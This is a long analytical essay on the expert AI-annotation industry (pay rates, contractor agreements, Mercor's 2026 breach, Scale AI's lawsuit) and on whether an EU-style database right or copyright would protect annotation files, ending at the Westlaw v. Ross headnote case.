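The top three rates come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, and the next two come from advertisements for Mercor's *IP Expert* and Mercor's *Geophysics Expert*. Recruiters offer these rates, but people don't always end up earning them. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first. The work was similar, but she also had to defeat the model in the same amount of time. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in one hour on a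 data project as another contractor earned in a week.

Higher pay and a poor job market have brought a lot of people into this work. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online data work. Mercor reports a network of more than five million experts, according to TrustList's article on its November 2026 fundraising, *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Fewer than 1% of them can be working in any given week. There is no general shortage of people willing to do the work, though there may well be a shortage of radiologists.

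### What annotators sign

Contractors give up the rights to their work before they start it. *Understanding your expert agreement*, a plain-language guide from Mercor's rival micro1, says that everything a contractor creates is the company's sole property. By signing the agreement, contractors "irrevocably assign all worldwide rights" and waive their moral rights, which in many countries let an author claim credit for a work and object to its distortion.

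Mercor's contractors sign an offer letter, a worker agreement and a "CIIAA", which usually stands for confidential information and invention assignment agreement. According to Mercor's help pages, these documents include clauses on intellectual property assignment, competition, solicitation and exclusivity. Under one of its agreements, workers may describe their job only in general terms, as providing expertise in their field to help a leading AI lab. They may not name the client even to colleagues on the same project. Some are so afraid of breaking this rule that they make up new code names to refer to the existing ones.

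The vendor also tries to keep experts from working directly for labs. In an October 2024 version of Mercor's *Terms of service*, workers promise not to work, paid or unpaid, for any client Mercor has introduced them to during the engagement or "for a period of 2 years following the termination of their engagement". California courts refuse to enforce many such agreements, but a contractor without a lawyer may still obey them. Where the restriction works, a cardiologist who has impressed a lab can't sell that lab more judgments directly.

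### Why a copied file costs the vendor little

In the example of the 2,000 marked contracts, the lab has paid $1.5m, of which $1m went to the lawyers and $500,000 to the vendor. If another lab gets hold of the file a year later, nobody has to give any of that money back. But if the second lab would otherwise have placed its own order, the vendor loses $500,000 of margin and the lawyers lose $1m of work. The lawyers therefore have more to lose from copying than the vendor that hired them.

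When one lab copies another's file instead of ordering its own, the first file still exists and someone has paid for it. Society goes without a second, similar file, which can be a saving. Copying reduces the supply of useful data only if the second file would have covered different cases, or if the first lab expects to be copied and decides not to order its file.

A copied file also loses value as models improve. A stumper is valuable because the current model fails it. Once a lab has trained on it, or a better model can answer it anyway, the lab needs harder ones. Rubrics and judgments about values probably stay useful longer.

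Copying could become a bigger risk for vendors if their customers change. Mercor told investors that by 2028 it expects to earn more from AI start-ups and large companies in other industries than from the developers of foundation models. Many small customers with similar needs might prefer a ready-made dataset, and a right against copying matters most for such data. But most of the planned sales are for testing and training each customer's own models, which is still commissioned work.

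### The breach at Mercor

Labs still care a good deal about leaks. Mercor confirmed that the March 2026 attack may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and other labs reconsidered theirs, according to a Wired story that appears in AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Meta's pause was still in force in July.

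OpenAI instead kept its Mercor projects running while it checked whether the attackers had reached its proprietary data sets, according to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*.

Meta's reaction is good evidence that secrecy matters to at least one large buyer. A set of rubrics shows which skills a lab is working on, where its model is weak and how the lab defines a good answer. A competitor could learn this by reading the file and then order its own annotations, without copying any of the file into its training data. A property right in the file would not prevent that. It would help if someone trained on the stolen annotations, but there are no public reports of anyone doing so.

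The leak doesn't appear to have reduced how much data labs order. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $760m at the end of 2025 and $2bn in June 2026, three months after the attack. Its estimate for the end of October is $3bn. Mercor might have grown faster without the breach. But if fear of copying were enough to stop labs from commissioning data, we would expect them to have cut back after the leak, and only Meta is reported to have stopped.

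The contractors had less say. The Next Web reported that by early April one proposed class action against Mercor covered more than 40,000 people. Mercor soon faced at least seven such suits, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. The suits allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. The screenshots may well have shown the workers' tasks. If so, Mercor's monitoring had been making extra copies of the material that its confidentiality clauses were meant to protect.

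### Scale AI's suit against Mercor

Scale AI was already losing customers when it sued its former executive Eugene Ling and Mercor in September 2025. Meta had bought a stake in Scale, and OpenAI and Google then phased out much of their work with it, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2025). OpenAI turned to Mercor for more specialised data. OpenAI and Google could leave without copying anything from Scale. They may not have wanted a supplier partly owned by a competitor to see what they ordered.

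Scale alleges that Ling contacted one of its largest customers on Mercor's behalf while he still worked for Scale, and that many of the documents he took concerned that customer. Law360's case summary, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), quotes Scale's description of the documents as "a roadmap for unfairly competing with Scale". TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor* printed Mercor's reply that it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. Mercor said that Ling had told it about old files in a personal Google Drive, that it had never opened them, and that it had offered to have him destroy them.

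As of May 2026, Law360's page listed no coverage after the filing, and neither side appears to have announced a settlement since. The court may still have to decide whether Mercor acquired or used any of the documents.

The reported allegations concern customer strategy and don't include theft of preference labels or rubrics, so a right in expert annotations would give Scale little extra help, however the case ends. It also wouldn't stop a vendor from hiring a rival's staff for what they know. An experienced project manager who knows how to get good rubrics from tired lawyers can take that skill to a competitor. Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI, reasoning that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

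### What limits supply and quality

Even if copying doesn't hold this market back, labs still complain that they can't get enough good data in difficult fields. One limit is the number of people with the relevant expertise. A hospital radiologist already has a well-paid job, so a vendor has to offer a high rate for an evening of her time. A property right wouldn't increase the number of radiologists. Vendors could pay them more if the right let them sell each file to several labs, but a lab that badly needs a radiologist can already raise its offer, and some do.

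The work is also unstable. Katya's second project released tasks in small batches with half an hour's notice, and workers dropped whatever they were doing to compete for them. A screenwriter who uses the name Mimi heard for five weeks that her project was about to restart. Mercor's *Intellectual Property Expert* listing advertises a place on a waiting list, and a suitable project might come up within a week or after several months. People with few alternatives will put up with this, but busy specialists are more likely to decline, which leaves vendors with the applicants who have the most free time. Cancellation fees and guaranteed hours would address the problem directly, while a right to stop copying would not keep a lab from cancelling work.

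Monitoring also affects quality. Mercor's contractors run Insightful, a program that records what they do on their computers, and they may lose pay for time it classifies as unproductive. Chris, a television writer, worried that managers would drop him for being slow. He switched the program off while reading instructions to shorten his recorded time, and kept working unpaid when he ran over.

A retail expert whose job was to write questions that AI models couldn't answer had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. To meet the shorter limits, she turned off Insightful, the software meant to keep her from using AI, and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her question so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result looked AI-written. All the vendors forbid this because they sell verified human judgment.

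These accounts come from workers who agreed to talk to a reporter, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk. Still, nearly all the workers described growing demands, shorter deadlines and lower pay. Vendor employees also described a constant struggle to filter out AI-written material.

Filtering is hard because a reviewer sees the finished text but not how someone produced it. Checking properly would mean having a second expert do some of the tasks independently and comparing the results, which might double the cost of those tasks. A lab can already pay for that today. Owning the data outright would not give a vendor a better way to detect a bad rubric.

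Of these limits, a property right looks best suited to fixing duplication. Suppose five labs each order 2,000 similar marked contracts, for a total of $7.5m. Lawyers would spend 50,000 hours on them, when one shared set would take 10,000. Nobody outside the vendors can measure how often this happens, because vendors keep their customers' orders secret, but labs working on the same professions must overlap a good deal.

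If vendors held a secure right, they could sell one file to all five labs at a much lower price. They can already do this under an ordinary contract by offering a discount to any lab that allows resale. If labs seldom take that offer, it is probably because they want data their competitors don't have or want to hide what they are working on. Labs would then insist on getting any new right when they placed an order, so most of these rights would end up with them and the five files would stay separate. A university that wanted to study one of the files would still have to ask a company that doesn't want to share it.

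Existing rights can restrict supply too. Mercor has also invited people to submit documents they had already written, but it refuses anything that is confidential, belongs to a current or former employer, or is under somebody else's copyright. Employers own much of what professionals write, so these conditions exclude a lot of realistic material, often for good reason. If annotations were property too, vendors would also have to refuse any that somebody else owned.

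### Giving the right to annotators

A different proposal is to give the right to the people who make the judgments. Under standard terms, they would immediately transfer it to the vendor. A contractor who has assigned all worldwide rights in her work to micro1, for example, would have assigned this one too, though the contract's wording might need a small change. The vendor could then pass the right on to the lab.

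Employment status also affects who owns what experts write. Mercor tells its workers that they are all independent contractors and that it can't convert their contracts into employment. Contractors have sued Scale AI and Surge AI in California, arguing that the companies should have treated them as employees. California generally requires a company to show, among other things, that a contractor is free from its control, though it makes exceptions for some professions. Using software to time a contractor's typing could weaken the company's case. Employees gain wages and benefits but have weaker claims as authors, because American copyright law automatically gives employers ownership of what employees write as part of their jobs. A new right modelled on copyright would probably follow the same rule.

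Deals for other kinds of data suggest that creators seldom receive much of the money. Of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 17 paid only intermediaries, including deals for journalists' articles and Reddit users' posts. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 public deals and found only six that mentioned sharing revenue with creators. Only one of the six had a published amount, $2,500. The 15 deals without revenue sharing that had published amounts totaled about $677m.

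These surveys mostly cover material that already existed, such as news, images and academic writing, whereas expert annotators are paid by the hour for new work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count Mercor's hourly rates as direct payment to creators. Annotators get no further payment when a lab goes on using their rubric for years.

The French newspaper Le Monde is an exception. Its journalists receive 25% of its AI licensing revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to the strength of the journalists' union. French law helped too. Since 2019 it has entitled journalists to an appropriate share of what publishers earn from a special right over press articles, and publishers negotiate the amount collectively with their staff. It also helped that the journalists knew about their employer's deals.

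Annotators have very little organisation. Data unions, in which contributors pool their data and bargain over it together, would try to provide it, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe these unions as being at an early stage. A union of Mercor contractors would struggle to identify potential members, because the contractors work under code names and can't discuss their clients. It also would not know what the lab had paid. American antitrust law can treat independent contractors who agree on their rates as competitors fixing a price, while employees have a protected right to bargain together. Winning the suits to be classified as employees might therefore increase annotators' bargaining power more than owning the data would.

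Unions would be most useful to specialists who are hard to replace, because for general work the vendor can turn to the five million other people on its list. Some of these specialists already have professional bodies. Mimi, for example, heard about Mercor in a Facebook group for members of the Writers Guild of America.

A legislature could get around the standard contract by making part of the right impossible to sign away. European law does this for films. An author or performer who transfers the rental right keeps a claim to fair payment, and any agreement to give up that claim is void. A similar rule for annotators might let the vendor and the lab use the data freely but require them to pay the annotator a share. Because annotators could not forbid use, the rule would avoid most of the problem of thousands of people each holding a veto.

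Each expert's royalty might be small. A 5% royalty on everything Mercor's customers paid in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $31m. Divided among 30,000 people, that is roughly $1,000 each for the six months, or about one average week's pay. The real figure would be lower, since more than 30,000 people must have worked for Mercor during that time. Labs could also recover the money by offering lower hourly rates. Someone like Katya, who needed the first month's rent, might well prefer a higher rate to a royalty.

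A share of the labs' own revenue could be worth far more, but someone would have to work out how much of it came from each annotation. Jia and colleagues want developers to attach a record of origin to every data set and model, so that payments can be matched to the data used. They acknowledge that filtering, training settings and chance affect what a model learns from a given piece of data, and that companies may not want to reveal how they train their models.

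The strongest case for paying experts a share concerns quality. Jia and colleagues argue that creators bought out with a single payment no longer have a financial reason to care whether the data are good or to keep accurate records. They therefore expect the supply of good and varied data to shrink. The growth in Mercor's revenue counts against the prediction about quantity, at least for now, but it doesn't address quality. The retail expert who turned to ChatGPT behaved as they would predict, since she was paid by the hour under a deadline and had nothing to gain if her stumper was good.

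Whether a royalty would have changed her mind depends on how it was divided. Suppose 500 people work on a file and share its royalties equally. If one of them works an extra hour that she values at $100, and this raises the file's royalties by $1,000, she receives only $2 of the increase, so she would do better to stop at the deadline. A royalty tied to each rubric would give her a stronger incentive, provided the lab tracked how often it used that rubric and reported this truthfully. A bonus for each rubric that a second expert approves would give her a similar incentive and pay out within weeks, and the vendor could write it into an ordinary contract.

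No vendor appears to have published a comparison of these methods. A vendor could run one fairly easily by randomly assigning similar projects to hourly pay alone, hourly pay with a royalty, or hourly pay with a bonus, and having independent experts grade the results without knowing how the annotators were paid.

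## Europe's database right since 1996

Since 1996, the European Union has given database makers a right to stop others from copying their data. The United States has considered a similar right several times but never adopted it. Comparing the two provides the longest-running evidence on whether such a right increases the supply of databases. That evidence covers products such as company directories and scientific or legal collections, not AI training data, so its relevance depends partly on whether European law would treat expert annotations the same way.

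### Why Europe created the right

Before 1996, the labour of compiling a list was enough to earn copyright in Britain and Ireland. France and most other continental countries required some originality, so a complete but unoriginal list of companies had little protection there. Britain held about half of Europe's market for online databases in 1992, according to *A drafting history and general overview of the Database Directive*. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, thought producers in countries with strong protection had an advantage over the rest.

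The European Commission also wanted Europe to catch up with the United States. When it proposed the directive in 1992, Europe accounted for 15% of commercial CD-ROM titles and the United States for 56%, according to the Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018).

European lawmakers limited copyright to databases with an original selection or arrangement, a stricter test than Britain's. They also created a separate right that required substantial investment in the database but not originality. The new right mostly replaced protection that British producers were losing, while in France it largely added to existing protection.

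### What the right protects

The directive defines a database as a collection of independent items, arranged systematically, that users can look up one at a time. A file of 10,000 preference labels, each stored with its question and the two answers, should meet that definition. If the maker has also invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, the right applies without registration.

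Courts have not required much investment. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an investment of €4,000 as enough in a case about a website that published patients' ratings of dentists. A court in Rome protected a database after its maker had entered 4,000 records, revised them and put them into a common format.

The maker can stop others from copying or republishing all or a substantial part of the contents. This goes further than copyright in a compilation, which a copier can avoid by taking the facts and rearranging them. How much counts as substantial is unclear, and national courts have set the threshold anywhere from 20% to 50% of a database. Users may take smaller amounts, but not repeatedly until they have rebuilt a substantial part.

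Protection lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment starts a new term. Critics point out that a constantly updated database might never lose protection. For many annotations, even the first 15 years would be far longer than necessary, because a question written to stump models loses most of its value once models can answer it.

The directive lets member states allow copying for teaching and non-commercial research, but not republication. A 2019 copyright directive added broader exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Research organisations may mine any database they can lawfully access, even if a contract forbids it. Companies may do the same unless the owner has reserved its rights. A data vendor would presumably reserve them, and it could argue that nobody has lawful access to a stolen file.

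### Who can hold it

Only EU nationals, residents and companies can hold the right. Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI are American, so each would have to make the database through an EU company with a real and continuing link to a member state's economy. Prolific is British, and new British databases made since Brexit qualify for a parallel right in Britain but not for the EU one.

The directive's preamble defines the maker of a database as whoever takes the initiative and the risk of investing, and it excludes subcontractors. When a lab orders and pays for 2,000 annotated contracts, it has a good claim to be the maker, with the vendor as its subcontractor. If the vendor produces the data before it has a buyer, the vendor would be the maker. Annotators would hardly ever qualify, since they are paid by the hour and don't invest in the database.

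The right in commissioned data would probably go to a lab that would have paid for the work anyway. Ownership is less clear if the vendor pays for recruitment and the lab pays for everything else, because both have taken some of the risk. Experts told the Commission that large projects could end up with joint owners who never intended to share anything.

### Are preference labels created or obtained?

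The most important case on the right was about a database of races, horses and jockeys kept by the British Horseracing Board, which organised the sport in Britain. The database cost £4m a year to assemble, according to the case summary *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*. The bookmaker William Hill took some of this information from newspapers and a subscription service and showed it on its betting website without a licence.

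The EU's highest court ruled in 2004 that "obtaining" means finding and collecting existing materials, so money spent on creating materials doesn't count. The board had decided when each race would take place and which horses would run, so it had created that information. It had also checked horses and owners before adding them to the list, but the court treated those checks as part of creation too. According to the European Court of Justice's press release (2004) on this case and three about football fixtures, a firm that creates its own data can still get protection if it shows a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the data that was separate from creating them.

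The court's adviser, Advocate General Christine Stix-Hackl, had recommended a more generous rule, under which the right would apply where creating data is inseparable from collecting and screening them, according to the legal news site Out-Law. Preference labels would almost certainly have qualified under that rule. Under the rule the court adopted, a vendor that can't separate creating labels from collecting and screening them would have trouble claiming the right.

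A copier would argue that the vendor creates the labels rather than collecting them, because no ranking of the two answers about warfarin and ibuprofen exists until a physician compares them. The vendor chooses the questions, writes the instructions and pays her to form an opinion. Paying a contractor to create something is still spending money on creation. When the racing case returned to the English courts, Lord Justice Jacob reasoned in the Court of Appeal's *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2005) that the board's official approval had turned a list of entries into new information. A physician's verdict on a chatbot's answer seems at least as new. William Hill won the appeal, as the blog post *WILLIAM HILL FIRST PAST THE POST* (2005) reported.

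The vendor would reply that it has no medical opinions of its own. It finds independent experts, checks their qualifications and collects their opinions, much as the German website collected patients' ratings of dentists. It could also cite an English ruling that football's organisers had a database right in live match data. The organisers had paid people to record goals, passes and fouls, and the court treated this as obtaining data.

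The comparison with football gives the vendor only limited support. A goal happens whether or not anyone records it, and the patients had formed views of their dentists before they visited the website, but the physician would never have ranked these two answers if the vendor hadn't asked her to. The stronger argument is that the labels are created, although no EU ruling has settled this for annotations.

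The vendor could still get protection through its other spending. Suppose it spends the $3m for the set of graded medical answers as follows:

| Expense | Cost | Counts if grades are created? | Counts if grades are obtained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and vetting physicians | $0.3m | No | Yes |
| Grading | $2.1m | No | Yes |
| Rechecking the finished grades | $0.4m | Yes | Yes |
| Organising the file and making it searchable | $0.2m | Yes | Yes |
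| **Total that counts** | **$3.0m** | **$0.6m** | **$3.0m** |

Even $0.6m is far more than the €4,000 that satisfied the German court. The vendor would have to prove that the rechecking was separate, and some Dutch and Italian courts want records that trace the investment. A design like ClinAlign's, where the majority of three physicians decides the label, would be harder to defend because the second and third opinions help create the label rather than verify an existing one.

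The distinction would also matter if someone copied only part of the file. Judges can find a small part substantial because of its quality, but they measure quality by how much the maker invested in obtaining, verifying or presenting that part, not by how useful it is. A competitor that took the hardest 5% of the cases might escape liability if nobody had rechecked them, even if every lab wanted those cases.

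Under this rule, a vendor would earn protection by paying a second specialist to check a judgment, but not by paying the first specialist to spend longer on it. The rule might improve quality if vendors currently check too little, but it might also shift their spending to whichever stage the law rewards.

### When copying threatens the investment

A later case made it harder to use the right against people who do little damage. CV-Online Latvia ran a website of job advertisements, and Melons ran a search engine that indexed the advertisements and linked back to them. The EU court ruled in 2021 that such copying can infringe the right only if it threatens the maker's chance of recovering its investment. National courts must also consider users' and competitors' interests in getting information and building new products from it.

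Suppose a lab obtains a copy of the graded medical answers that it would otherwise have paid $0.8m for. The vendor has an obvious case against it. Now suppose the university with a budget of $20,000 also obtains a copy, uses it to test chatbots for safety and publishes only the results. The vendor has lost very little, and a court might refuse to stop the research. But the university would have to risk a lawsuit to find out, and its lawyers might advise it not to do the research.

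### Machine-generated data and the reforms under discussion

Machines now record enormous amounts of data, and it is often unclear whether they create the data or obtain them. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a motorway company's right in its toll records, reasoning that the cars had been on the road before the system recorded them. If other courts had followed that reasoning, a carmaker might have claimed the readings from its customers' cars and kept them from independent garages.

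The Commission announced a review of the directive in 2021, with a focus on this kind of data, according to its *EU copyright law* page on databases. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, then excluded data from connected products and their related services from the database right.

The exclusion wouldn't cover a physician's ranking just because she entered it on a laptop. It might cover recordings from a connected stethoscope, but probably not a cardiologist's comments on them. It doesn't automatically cover labels written by an AI model, because a model running on a company's server isn't a connected product in this sense.

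The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), still under negotiation, would make further changes to the Data Act and repeal the Open Data Directive, which deals with the reuse of government data. It would not amend or repeal the Database Directive, though a change to the Data Act could still alter the exclusion. Member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament will probably adopt its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

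The Commission is also reviewing copyright and may propose a law in 2027, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* (2026). The Commission's autumn consultation asked about AI, online piracy, payments to musicians and scientific research. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis* (2026) doesn't list the database right among the topics.

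Researchers hope a planned European Research Area Act will include wider exceptions. Writing for the campaign group Knowledge Rights 21, Wyber (2026) warned in *It's Good to Be Back (But It's Going to Be Busy…)* that lawmakers might leave the exceptions for later copyright legislation. None of these plans appears to strengthen protection for annotations.

### What happened to database production

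Nobody registers databases, so there is no official count of them. Both of the Commission's evaluations relied on the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalogue. The Commission asked companies and researchers for better statistics before the 2018 evaluation, but nobody could supply any.

| Year | European listings | What had happened to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3,092 | The deadline for adopting it had just passed |
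| 2001 | 4,085 | All the member states of the time had adopted it |
| 2004 | 3,095 | The EU court narrowed it in November |
| 2013 | 4,684 | The narrower version still applied |

The number of European listings rose by 32% in three years and then fell almost back to its starting level. Between 2002 and 2004, Europe's share of the directory fell from 33% to 24%, while the American share rose from 62% to 72%. The European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005) concluded that the right had "no proven impact" on the production of databases.

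European listings then rose sharply until 2008 and fell again after 2011. In 2013 the United States had 14,604 listings, about three times as many as Europe. Europe's share of their combined listings was roughly 25% in 2004 and 24% in 2013. The directive was supposed to help Europe catch up, but Europe's share had only stopped falling.

American producers managed this without a database right, and American copyright doesn't cover unoriginal collections of facts. Members of Congress introduced several bills to create such a right, most recently H.R. 3261 in 2003, but all failed. Lawmakers worried about indirectly creating property in data, and they thought existing protection was enough.

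Many database companies opposed the idea too, according to *An Evidence-Free Zone*, a chapter of legal scholar James Boyle's book on the public domain. They said they could protect themselves with contracts and passwords, and that a new right might restrict access to facts they needed for their own products. Boyle adds that the owners of the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw were earning profit margins above 20% in the American market while asking for more protection.

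Research by the lawyer Stephen Maurer, which Boyle also describes, provides the clearest sign that the right had some effect. Many new companies entered the European market just after countries adopted the right in about 1998, and then entry fell back to its earlier rate. Over the next three years Britain gained about 200 databases. Germany gained nearly 300, but about 200 of them soon disappeared. France had little net change, and its number of providers fell sharply. The United States gained about 900 in the same period.

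### What the figures can and can't prove

Boyle treats Europe and the United States as a natural experiment, because Europe adopted the database right and the United States, a similar economy, didn't. He considers the single burst of new firms too small a benefit to justify a permanent restriction on competition.

But a successful right would also produce roughly a single burst of new databases. If better protection makes 300 more databases profitable, companies create those 300 and entry then returns to its normal rate. The test is whether the extra databases survive. Most of Germany's didn't, and by 2004 the European total was back at its 1998 level, which is stronger evidence against the right than the slowdown in entry.

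The rise and fall in European listings coincided with the dotcom boom and bust, when investors put money into internet companies and then withdrew it. American companies went through the same bust and increased their share, so the bust can't easily explain why Europe fell behind. But the United States is an imperfect comparison. It also had a larger common-language market and an established lead in the industry, so the two economies would probably have developed differently even with identical laws.

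Comparing European countries with each other avoids some of these problems. The right added the least protection in Britain, which had already protected databases that took a lot of work. If the right had strongly encouraged production, France should have gained more than Britain, but the opposite happened. This is only weak evidence, since Britain also had an established industry and the English language.

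The comparison between 1998 and 2004 may also miss part of the effect, because lawmakers approved the directive in 1996 and some companies may have started investing before 1998.

The court's ruling came in November 2004, too late to explain the earlier decline. The growth after 2004 also doesn't show that a narrower right works better. Many publishers were putting their databases online in those years, and the Gale Directory mostly covers publishers who gathered their data from outside sources, whom the ruling hardly affected.

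The directory also counts listings without measuring their quality. A neglected list of restaurants and a carefully maintained medical database each count as one. If a publisher merges five overlapping databases into one better product, the total falls by four. For expert annotations, where quality is the main concern, this is a serious gap in the evidence.

The lack of a proven effect therefore doesn't show that the right had no effect. A permanent 5% increase in European production would have added about 155 listings to the 1998 base. The directory couldn't have revealed an effect of that size, because its total rose and then fell by about 1,000 for other reasons or ones nobody has identified. The figures do make a large, lasting increase unlikely, since something else would have had to cancel it almost exactly.

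### What database makers said

The Commission also surveyed the European database industry for its 2005 evaluation. Publishers, who had an interest in keeping the right, insisted that it was crucial to their business.

A public consultation in 2017 drew 113 responses, 67 of them from database owners. Of the owners who answered the question, 50.8% agreed that the right had encouraged investment in advanced data processing or stimulated database production. Among all respondents, 41.3% agreed and 45.2% disagreed. Anyone could take part, and publishers were the largest group among those who named their sector.

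Fisher, Chicot and colleagues (2019), in *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC*, ran a separate online survey for the Commission. Of the 171 responses, 105 came from people who made or used databases. Most database makers said the right had not influenced their decisions to invest in collecting data, setting up a database or checking its contents.

Unlike the consultation, this evidence concerns the makers' own decisions, but it comes mostly from people who don't sell their databases. Among respondents, 63% gave the public free access to their databases or made them only for internal use, and only about a quarter of makers sold or licensed theirs. A right that protects sales would naturally matter little to people who don't sell anything. Answers from commercial producers who had no buyer when they started work would be more useful, but the Commission's evaluation doesn't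 give a figure for them.

The surveys provide more evidence about how owners use the right. In the consultation, 72.1% of respondents relied on contracts always or in most cases, and 57.6% relied on the database right that often. Experts said that companies generally ignore the right when they negotiate licences and use it once there is a dispute. Owners valued the right mainly as protection against people who were not their customers, because a contract binds only customers.

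A data vendor lacks that protection after a leak like the one at Mercor. Even with it, the vendor would have to prove the copying. Owners told the Commission that this is expensive when the copier has reformatted the data or merged them with other data. It would be even harder once a model had trained on them.

### Did the right stop people from using data?

The 2018 evaluation found no significant case in which the right had blocked access to data. Users considering a database worried more about its price and contract terms than about the right. For them, the right mainly meant one more permission to check and clear before they could combine or share data.

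In Fisher and colleagues' survey, 48% of users reported no extra costs from the right, and none reported high costs. In the consultation, by contrast, 63.5% of users who expressed an opinion thought the costs outweighed the benefits. Three-quarters of respondents from research and universities thought the directive failed to balance the interests of owners and users, though only nine respondents said they worked in that sector.

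The right did hinder some people who wanted to reuse data. French local authorities used it to refuse a genealogy website permission to reuse their records, until France's highest administrative court ruled in 2017 that they couldn't. An adviser on public data told the Commission that authorities elsewhere had blocked census figures, maps and traffic data. In 2013 the EU court ruled against a service that let users search several used-car websites at once. Such a service is useful to buyers, but the court saw it as close to a competing product built on somebody else's investment.

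One reason the right hasn't caused larger problems may be that people seldom think about it. The European library association EBLIDA (2006) told the Commission that Europe had coped with the directive "by almost totally ignoring it". Libraries had been combining one another's catalogues for years, and each catalogue is a database. If every library had asked for permission, or every owner had demanded it, the costs might have been much higher. AI companies have more money at stake than libraries and would probably take a new right more seriously.

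Abandoned research is also hard to count, partly because a scientist who gives up on a project may not know whether the database right, copyright or the contract was the obstacle. The Commission's finding is good evidence that the narrow right Europe has had since 2004 has not locked up data on a wide scale. A broader right that clearly covered created data could have different effects.

Removing the database right wouldn't necessarily give users more freedom. In a 2015 case about Ryanair's flight data, the EU court ruled that the directive's guarantees for users don't apply to databases that neither copyright nor the database right protects. The owner of such a database can forbid even small extracts by contract, if national law allows it. If a court decided that a file of preference labels had no protection, the vendor could therefore impose stricter terms on its customers than if the file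 were protected. Neither those terms nor the database right would restrict people who hadn't signed the contract.

### Data that only one organisation can supply

A right over the racing database was also dangerous because only the British Horseracing Board could say which horses would officially run in a race. Lawyers call this sole-source data. However much a bookmaker spent on its own research, it would still have to copy or buy the board's list. If the board could forbid copying, it could charge bookmakers almost anything, or refuse to deal with some of them.

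There was also little reason to reward the board for producing the list, because it needed the list to organise races. The Commission made the same point in 2018 about football leagues, which still publish fixtures without a database right. By refusing to count the cost of creating data, the court avoided giving a monopoly to companies that would have produced the data anyway.

Unlike fixture lists, expert annotations usually have substitutes. If a vendor refuses to license its physicians' rankings, a lab can hire other physicians and show them the same pairs of answers. This limits what the vendor can charge, because a lab that could produce an equivalent file for $3m won't pay more than that for a licence. Speculative annotations also differ from fixture lists because the vendor makes them only to sell them. The reasons for leaving created data unprotected are therefore weaker for speculative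 annotations than for racing lists, even though the court's wording seems to exclude both from protection.

Some experts have proposed protecting a database only if its maker can show that it wouldn't have invested without the right. This rule would favour speculative data over commissioned data, as the economic argument suggests it should. But a vendor could always claim that it would have stayed out of the market, and a judge would have little evidence to test the claim.

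The university with $20,000 can't pay for relabelling that costs $3m. A lab that can afford it still needs the questions and answers, which the vendor may own or keep secret. For a rare disease, the vendor may already have hired most of the available specialists under agreements that restrict them from working directly for the lab.

A second set of labels may also fail to replace the first. The ClinAlign physicians often disagreed with one another, so new physicians would reproduce some judgments and reverse others. That may not matter much to a lab that wants to train a model on typical medical opinion, but a researcher who wants to check a published result or compare a new model with last year's needs the original labels. Once a field uses one set of labels as its standard test, that set is nearly sole-source, even if anyone could produce a similar one.

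Relabelling also adds to duplicated work, leaving experts less time for new cases. Some duplication is useful because it reveals disagreement and error, but a project that wanted second opinions could request them.

European lawmakers discussed compulsory licences for databases that might become monopolies when they were drafting the directive, but left them out of the final version. Such a rule requires owners to license their data on reasonable terms, so they can earn money from it but can't refuse access. For a widely used medical test for AI models, a regulator could set a low fee for universities and a higher one for AI companies. The licence would also need to keep the answers out of training data, because a model trained on them could score well without being any safer.

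## Westlaw's headnotes and copyright in expert judgments

The United States never adopted a database right, so an American data vendor whose file reaches an innocent third party must rely mainly on copyright, which depends on originality rather than investment. In September 2026 a federal appeals court considered how much originality a short professional judgment needs for copyright protection. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, had sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for training an AI search engine on summaries that Westlaw's editors had written.

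### From headnotes to graded answers

Lawyers who work for Westlaw read court opinions and write headnotes, which are short statements of an opinion's points of law. Under their guidelines, a headnote should be no more than 800 characters where possible and include enough context to make sense to somebody who hasn't read the opinion. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises. Anyone may copy the opinions themselves, because American law gives no copyright in what judges write for a court.

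Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers type a question in plain English and get relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. The program could only return existing text, so it wasn't generative AI, but it still needed examples of which passages answer a question. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, and Ross used the company LegalEase Solutions to get around the refusal, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*.

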